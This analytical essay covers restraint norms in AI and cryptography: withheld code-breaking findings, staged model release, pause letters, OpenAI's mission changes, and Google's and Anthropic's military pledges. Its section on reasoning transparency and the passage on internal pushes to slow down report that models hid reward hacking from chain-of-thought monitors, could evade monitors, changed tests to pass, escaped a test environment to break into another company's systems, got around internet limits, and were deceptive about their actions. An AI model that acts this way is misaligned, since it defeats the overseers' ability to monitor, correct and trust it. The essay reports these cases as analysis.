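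Accounts of what happened next conflict. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google had nearly stopped in November and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei could not establish whether all three had paused. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took a later statement by two of the companies to mean that they were still testing. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine the research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. This may explain the difference, since most of the work could have stopped while some continued.

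The public learned of this in a confusing order. In November Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers a separate set of results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Rumours spread that someone had broken encryption. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, one man who had been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title, and others decoded it by the next morning. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. A new review group of more than 20 cryptographers found that the main attack needed a quantum computer and fell far short of breaking the standards. Critics said that a few weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused needless panic. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blamed the commentators instead and praised the outside review.

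The more serious findings were still secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, but he would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, and that Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

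On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the text published by OpenAI, the companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

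### Who decides now

Under the 1981 scheme, an author could hear the NSA's reasons, appeal to a committee and publish anyway. In 2026 a few companies owned both the models and the results, and their managers settled the matter with the government. The NSA's request also went further than the 1981 scheme, because it covered the research as well as the papers. No outside committee is known to have examined the decision. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put in. The joint statement gives none of this information about the withheld weaknesses.

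The companies had their own reasons to stay quiet. Publishing an attack on systems that people still use could harm their customers, and cryptographers usually give the makers of a flawed product time to repair it before they publish. AI companies had used a similar argument for releasing models in stages. The companies also depend on the government's goodwill, since VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. They might therefore have withheld the methods without any request, but the pause in research probably owes more to the NSA. The pause seems to have been a sacrifice for the companies, because their statement cites a warning by Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

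According to Faisal's summary of a Reuters report, the NSA is now considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with the models. These measures would be closer to the powers Inman wanted than to the voluntary review he got. Nobody has decided whether the proposals will become formal rules.

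How long the secret can last depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. Older secrets give a rough guide. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography before the Americans did, and the British government acknowledged it only in 1997. The IBM designers of a cipher that became an American standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

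| Finding | Found in secret | Found again in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, GCHQ | 1976, Stanford | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | 1973, GCHQ | 1977, MIT | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, IBM | 1990, Weizmann Institute | 16 years |

The table leaves out anything that agencies have kept secret, so it probably makes rediscovery look faster than it usually was. But only a few people made these discoveries, and they worked at human speed. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Any other laboratory with a similar model and enough computing power might do so too, and it would have a head start because it would know from the announcements that there was something to find. Defensive measures may have narrowed the search further.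 According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard. Outsiders could draw conclusions from that, much as Flerov did in 1942 from the missing papers on fission.

The silence has to last only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. The companies plan to finish by the middle of 2027, but Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. For information that must stay private for years, even a quick replacement may be too late. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. By the mathematician Michele Mosca's inequality, information can be exposed while it still needs to be secret if x + y > z, where x is how long it must stay secret, y is how long the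 replacement takes and z is how long it takes an adversary to break the old system. If a company needs one year to switch and a rival finds a usable attack in three, messages sent just before the switch stay private for only two years.

Davida's worry about the NSA's two jobs also applies to letting the agency see new attacks before others do. The agency could use those attacks against foreign systems for as long as the systems remained in use. So far, it has publicly urged everyone to replace the vulnerable cryptography faster, which would make such attacks less useful to it.

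## Norms among AI researchers: publication, impact statements and calls to pause

In the 2010s most AI researchers published as freely as academic cryptographers. They posted papers online before peer review, often with the code, and large companies allowed this, partly because good researchers avoided employers that kept their work secret. By 2023 the leading American companies had stopped explaining how they built their best models. AI researchers have also tried to establish norms about considering the effects of their work, slowing it down, and training models that reason in writing.

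### GPT-2 and staged release

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text and can then write new text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced one called GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), followed by one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases it worked with outside researchers and looked for misuse, but found little evidence of it.

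OpenAI had published its previous model without such a delay, so the worry about misuse probably changed its timetable. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell and the decision brought it a lot of publicity. Some critics thought publicity was the motive.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to release a copy but decided against it after talking to OpenAI. The norm of withholding could work only if everyone with the skill and money to copy the model followed it. By then, withholding the full model also protected little, because its text was only slightly more credible than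 that of the version already public. Readers in a study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the public version.

Staged release never became a fixed rule. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the stages have no standard length, and describes how one attempt failed in 2022. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days. Meta's LLaMA model leaked about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers in February 2023.

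### Is the secrecy about safety or competition?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training method from the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Google's change of policy also followed a commercial shock, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Three months after the launch, in February 2023, Google's head of AI told researchers they could share papers only once the work had become a product, according to the *Washington Post*. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

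An AI company worried only about safety would withhold dangerous methods and publish harmless facts. Since 2023 Stanford researchers have scored AI developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed the criteria. The items scored in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* include a developer's five largest sources of data and the name of the program that collects web pages, and Google got the point for naming the program. Either fact could help a rival or a copyright holder preparing a lawsuit, but it is hard to see how it could help a terrorist.

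Companies can disclose a lot about danger while keeping their methods secret. For its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google published 217 pages on safety and security in October 2026 and a 14-page model card. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, points out that even the account of the safeguards is vague, and attributes this to trade secrets. Too much detail might also help people get around the safeguards, so a company can have both safety and competitive reasons to withhold it. Keeping weights private likewise protects a company's investment and lets it monitor users or withdraw a model. Safety better explains why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld code-breaking methods in 2026, but the government was also involved in that decision.

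Competition can also make companies more open. A developer that is behind can win users and goodwill by giving its model away. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing, and a paper describing how it trained the model. Days later Sam Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and that August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It first tested whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous, so safety affected the release process, but the timing suggests that competition affected the decision to release them.

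Competition therefore seems to explain most of the secrecy, and would probably have produced it without any worry about misuse. Developers abandoned the older norm of openness once publishing meant helping commercial rivals. Withholding a method also delays its spread for only a limited time while other developers publish theirs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

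### Ethics codes and impact statements

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, in 11 situations adapted mainly from online forums and earlier research.

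Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that would cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

This is evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on a question that divided people evenly. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. Because the decisions were imaginary, the experiment could not show whether a real developer would use a code to justify refusing an order. Earlier experiments in other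 professions had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

Knowing about a real scandal may have influenced the students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. But McNamara and colleagues did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may be more scrupulous anyway.

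A conference has more power than a code of conduct because it can reject papers. The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) introduced impact statements in 2020 to get authors to consider harmful uses and "the consequences of failure" as well as benefits, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Reviewers could not reject a paper over the statement alone, but they could flag ethical concerns. The organisers sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. Ethics review visibly affected about one in 900 of the more than 9,000 submissions.

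*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analyses 300 impact statements by theme, including how specific and how certain authors were about consequences. Authors had little official guidance, and those doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no impact on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements and compares them by subject, country and type of employer. Neither study could show whether anyone chose a different project because of the requirement. Probably few did, since authors usually wrote the statement after finishing the research. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

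### What highly cited papers value

Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for the norms that AI researchers follow without being asked. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), they examined 100 of the most cited papers published at NeurIPS and another leading conference in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team went through more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which values each paper promoted. Two people separately labelled 40 per cent of the papers, and their agreement scored 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

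An early version of the study found that 87 per cent of the papers valued performance, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise were also common values. In the published version, 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

Researchers may consider harms without mentioning them in a technical paper, and the most cited papers may not be typical. These papers also all predate the NeurIPS requirement. Still, researchers write papers to win over reviewers, so the strengths they emphasize are a fair guide to what the field rewards. *Metaethical Perspectives* argues that these rewards reinforce themselves. Papers that beat the previous best score get attention, others then compete on the same measures, and this has often meant training larger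 models. If that is right, an unwritten preference for performance has steered AI research much more than the ethics requirements have.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach by using software to classify the values in abstracts across computer science. It leaves the relation between values and funding for later work, so it cannot show whether researchers' values determine funding or adapt to it.

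### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

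There is no evidence that any laboratory paused. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and launched it publicly in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not suggest that it had changed his plans.

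Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing to do technical research. It is weaker against the letter's other aim of giving governments and laboratories time to set up oversight, because that did not require a more capable model.

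In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported over 50,000 names. Again, no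 laboratory is on record as having changed its schedule in response.

In the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, Berg and his colleagues asked others to put off experiments that they were putting off themselves. Most people who signed the 2023 and 2025 appeals had no large model to stop training, so they were asking others to make the sacrifice. Musk was an exception, but he went ahead with AI development.

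### Requests from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed it up so much that nobody could control the results. They said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask anyone to stop yet.

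Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories disagreed about how useful a slowdown would be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another company, wanted the laboratories to start designing the arrangements voluntarily.

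The appeal came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. That incident makes it difficult to credit the appeal with what the companies did next. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It then cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI's customers would not have wanted such a model, so the company might well have cancelled the release without the appeal.

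Anthropic's case is closer to a response to the calls for restraint. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start the initial training of its next model in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions) and denied that a particular incident had caused it. He said that even six weeks was substantial when American competitors are usually no more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

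A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing, before it sold shares to the public, and it kept releasing new products. Its share price rose nearly 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, although an index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. But the post accepts that some delay did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing the slowdown is ahead.

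If Amodei is right about how close the rivals are, Anthropic gives something up by delaying. It is too early to say whether they will use the time to catch up. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and notes that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. If so, one company's delay would move some of the most advanced work to its competitors without much reducing the total.

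### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of other AI models, to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. This plan often appears in its written reasoning.

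In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalised whenever it wrote about cheating learned to hide its intention and went on cheating. That July, researchers from several leading companies and universities urged developers to preserve the ability to read models' reasoning. Google now says that it avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, and encourages the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent.

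Google has also measured what happens when training goes against this norm. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, in which the training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training:

- words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning
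- features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent
- the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, as the suspicious features did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who checked only what the model wrote would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

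Self-interest may help this norm to last. Google calls monitoring reasoning one of its most effective techniques for catching misbehaviour, and uses the findings to fix flaws in its training environments. A company that penalises the reasoning makes its own monitoring less effective. It also benefits from leaving the reasoning alone whether or not its rivals do the same, whereas a laboratory that withholds a paper gains little if a rival publishes the same result. Developers might therefore have adopted the practice without a shared norm once they had seen the evidence. The public appeals probably spread that evidence and made it more embarrassing to ignore.

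Developers are still tempted to break the norm because a penalty makes a model look better on paper, and outsiders usually can't tell how a company trained its model. The public knows about Google's run because Google reported it. Developers can also weaken monitoring without penalising the reasoning directly. thezvi suspects that indirect pressure during training is one reason monitoring is getting harder, and reports that Argon can often evade the monitors when it has a motive, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Cheng adds that an earlier Google model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which nobody had noticed because no test for this existed when the model came out.

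So far, following the norm has meant giving up a training method that works badly. Companies would find it much harder to follow if models could reason faster or more cheaply in a form that people cannot read, because a company that kept to written reasoning would have a slower or more expensive product than a rival that did not.

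## The founding missions and weapons pledges of AI companies

AI researchers have had little besides disapproval to enforce the norms they set for one another. A company can also write a purpose into its legal documents, hire people who share it and put limits in its contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and Google adopted limits on military work after its staff protested.

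### OpenAI's early promises

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole and said it would not need to make money. It also said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, hoping that its goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field". An early OpenAI page about the company described its staff of 60 as dedicated to the mission regardless of opportunities for selfish gain. There is some evidence that this appeal worked. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, but he told *The New York Times* that he had turned down offers several times as large.

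In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that is still on its website. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, and has never announced that one qualified.

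By then OpenAI was short of money. According to Fortune (2019), Musk, the largest early donor, had cut back his support, and corporate laboratories often didn't pay market rates for computing because their parent companies had huge cloud businesses. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost money.

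In 2023 OpenAI said that its cap on investors' returns removed an incentive to chase unlimited profit at the risk of releasing something catastrophically dangerous. By that reasoning, a higher cap restores some of the incentive. *The Economist* reported the same year that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, from 100 to about 250 times the investment in five years.

### The board dismisses Altman

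On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The directors never gave a specific safety reason for removing Altman, so his removal is weak evidence that the mission lost to money. A law firm that reviewed the decision attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence of the limits of the board's power. The directors had the formal authority to remove anyone, but in practice they needed the staff and Microsoft to go along. Many employees had joined for the mission, but they were also about to sell shares in a deal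 that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal at risk.

### Two attorneys general and a lawsuit

In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, money that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. Its first plan for doing so would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

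They had this leverage because OpenAI was legally a charity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case were "all of humanity". Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had also petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told the state that the petition rested on serious misconceptions.

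In October 2025 both states agreed not to object to a revised plan. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints all the directors of the new business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
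- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the mission of the business.

An ordinary company would not have had to negotiate any of this. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that experts and advocates still had concerns. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, wrote in The Conversation that all but one of the directors sat on both boards and would largely be overseeing themselves. He also wrote that by keeping only 26 per cent of the shares, the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That confuses ownership with control, since the nonprofit still chooses every director. However, the events of 2023 suggest that people with a large financial stake can overrule a board without a vote.

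Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose. His case depended on whether early messages between the founders had created a charitable trust, which the restructuring then violated (Fortune, 2026). Altman and OpenAI said there had never been a promise to stay a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 a jury decided within two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

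### The word "safely"

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax filing, which the tax authority can use to judge whether they still deserve their charitable status. Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | What changed in the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | First version: help the world build "safe AI technology", with no need for financial return, and share plans openly |
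| 2018–2019 | The promise to share plans openly disappears |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022–2023 | AI should now be of a kind that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

Ebrahim noticed the last change, which OpenAI filed in late 2025. He took it as an explicit signal that the company was putting profits ahead of safety, and warned that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for a goal that appears in neither mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI still says on its website that the mission requires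 advancing safety.

The change is not very dramatic. The word "safely" was in only two of the earlier filings, not all of them as Gioino writes, although all of them mentioned safe AI. The remaining sentence is also close to the wording of the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not invent a weaker mission for its investors. The deletion of the phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return is probably more revealing. That phrase had stayed in the filings for years after OpenAI took on investors who expected a return.

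In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles, including "democratization" and "adaptability". Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He also reserved the right to change position. The Decoder read the principles as a justification of OpenAI's business decisions, and they do defend its heavy spending on computing.

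Altman did not withdraw the promise, although the new principles don't mention helping a rival and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still online that June, the agreement with California requires the company to publish it, and under Delaware's conditions the business will use the Charter's principles. The clause may therefore still be formally in force, though OpenAI alone decides when it applies.

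OpenAI's mission probably affected whom it hired, and it gave two states a say over the company's structure. The mission did not keep OpenAI open about its methods, permanently limit its investors' returns or keep it out of a commercial race. OpenAI backed away from those promises as it needed more money or faced stronger competitors. The nonprofit did keep control of the company in 2025, when two state officials with legal powers insisted on it.

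### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and Google became a subcontractor. After the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google said the software was for non-offensive uses, but leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow from $15 million to $250 million a year.

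On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract. Six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. He pledged that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, for surveillance that violated international norms, or for anything that contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google decided to leave Maven before it made the pledge, so the staff deserve the credit for that decision. The pledge might not have ruled Maven out, because its ban on weapons covered technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and Google could have argued that labelling video had a different purpose. Pichai also said that Google would go on working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

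Google turned down some business afterwards. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required and was not the favourite to win, so it may have given up little by withdrawing. That December it said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition, which Amazon was already selling to police forces.

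Google took on other work that its critics thought the principles should have excluded. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. Google said the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. In 2022 it won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Protests in 2018 had changed company policy, but in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after similar protests against the Israeli contract. It said it fired them for disrupting its offices.

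On 4 February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the list of uses it had ruled out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that a global competition in AI was under way and that democracies should lead it. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but rules out no specific use. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders had reportedly obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff through a new platform, GenAI.mil.

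The pledge seems to have kept Google out of some contracts for a few years, and staff could cite it when they objected to others. But it did little to slow the military's use of AI. Other companies took over Google's work on Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company that had no such objection to military work, became Maven's leading contractor and in 2024 won a $480 million contract for the system.

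### Anthropic's two limits

Congress used the Mansfield Amendment to restrict what research the armed forces could fund, while in 2026 a supplier tried to restrict how they could use its product.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about the dangers of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

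In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the negotiations, mostly from facts neither side disputed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

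The two limits rested on different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up with what AI made possible. An agency can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable, but he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. Google's 2018 pledge had been much broader.

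Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use, so even if the Pentagon had accepted its terms, Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening otherwise to label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats treated the company as both dangerous and essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. When the formal letter arrived, Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the law allowed only a much narrower ban,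 and offered the military Anthropic's models at nominal cost during the changeover.

Anthropic kept to its limits under government pressure, despite the financial risk. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company told an appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The refusal may also have won it admirers, recruits and customers, but few companies would take such a risk as a marketing strategy. Yet in the same week Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its models became too dangerous to control, according to Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN report *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. It gave up that promise because of its competitors.

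Anthropic's founding purpose probably affected its decision. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He had an obvious reason to say this even if it was untrue, but OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI's policies had banned all military use until January 2024. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the norm had more support among AI workers than among their employers.

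A rival took the contract, but it is much less clear whether it also took on the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that is true, Anthropic's limits prevented nothing, at least for now. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on their own "safety layer", but outsiders cannot check whether it excludes the same uses. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo and later apologised for the memo's tone.

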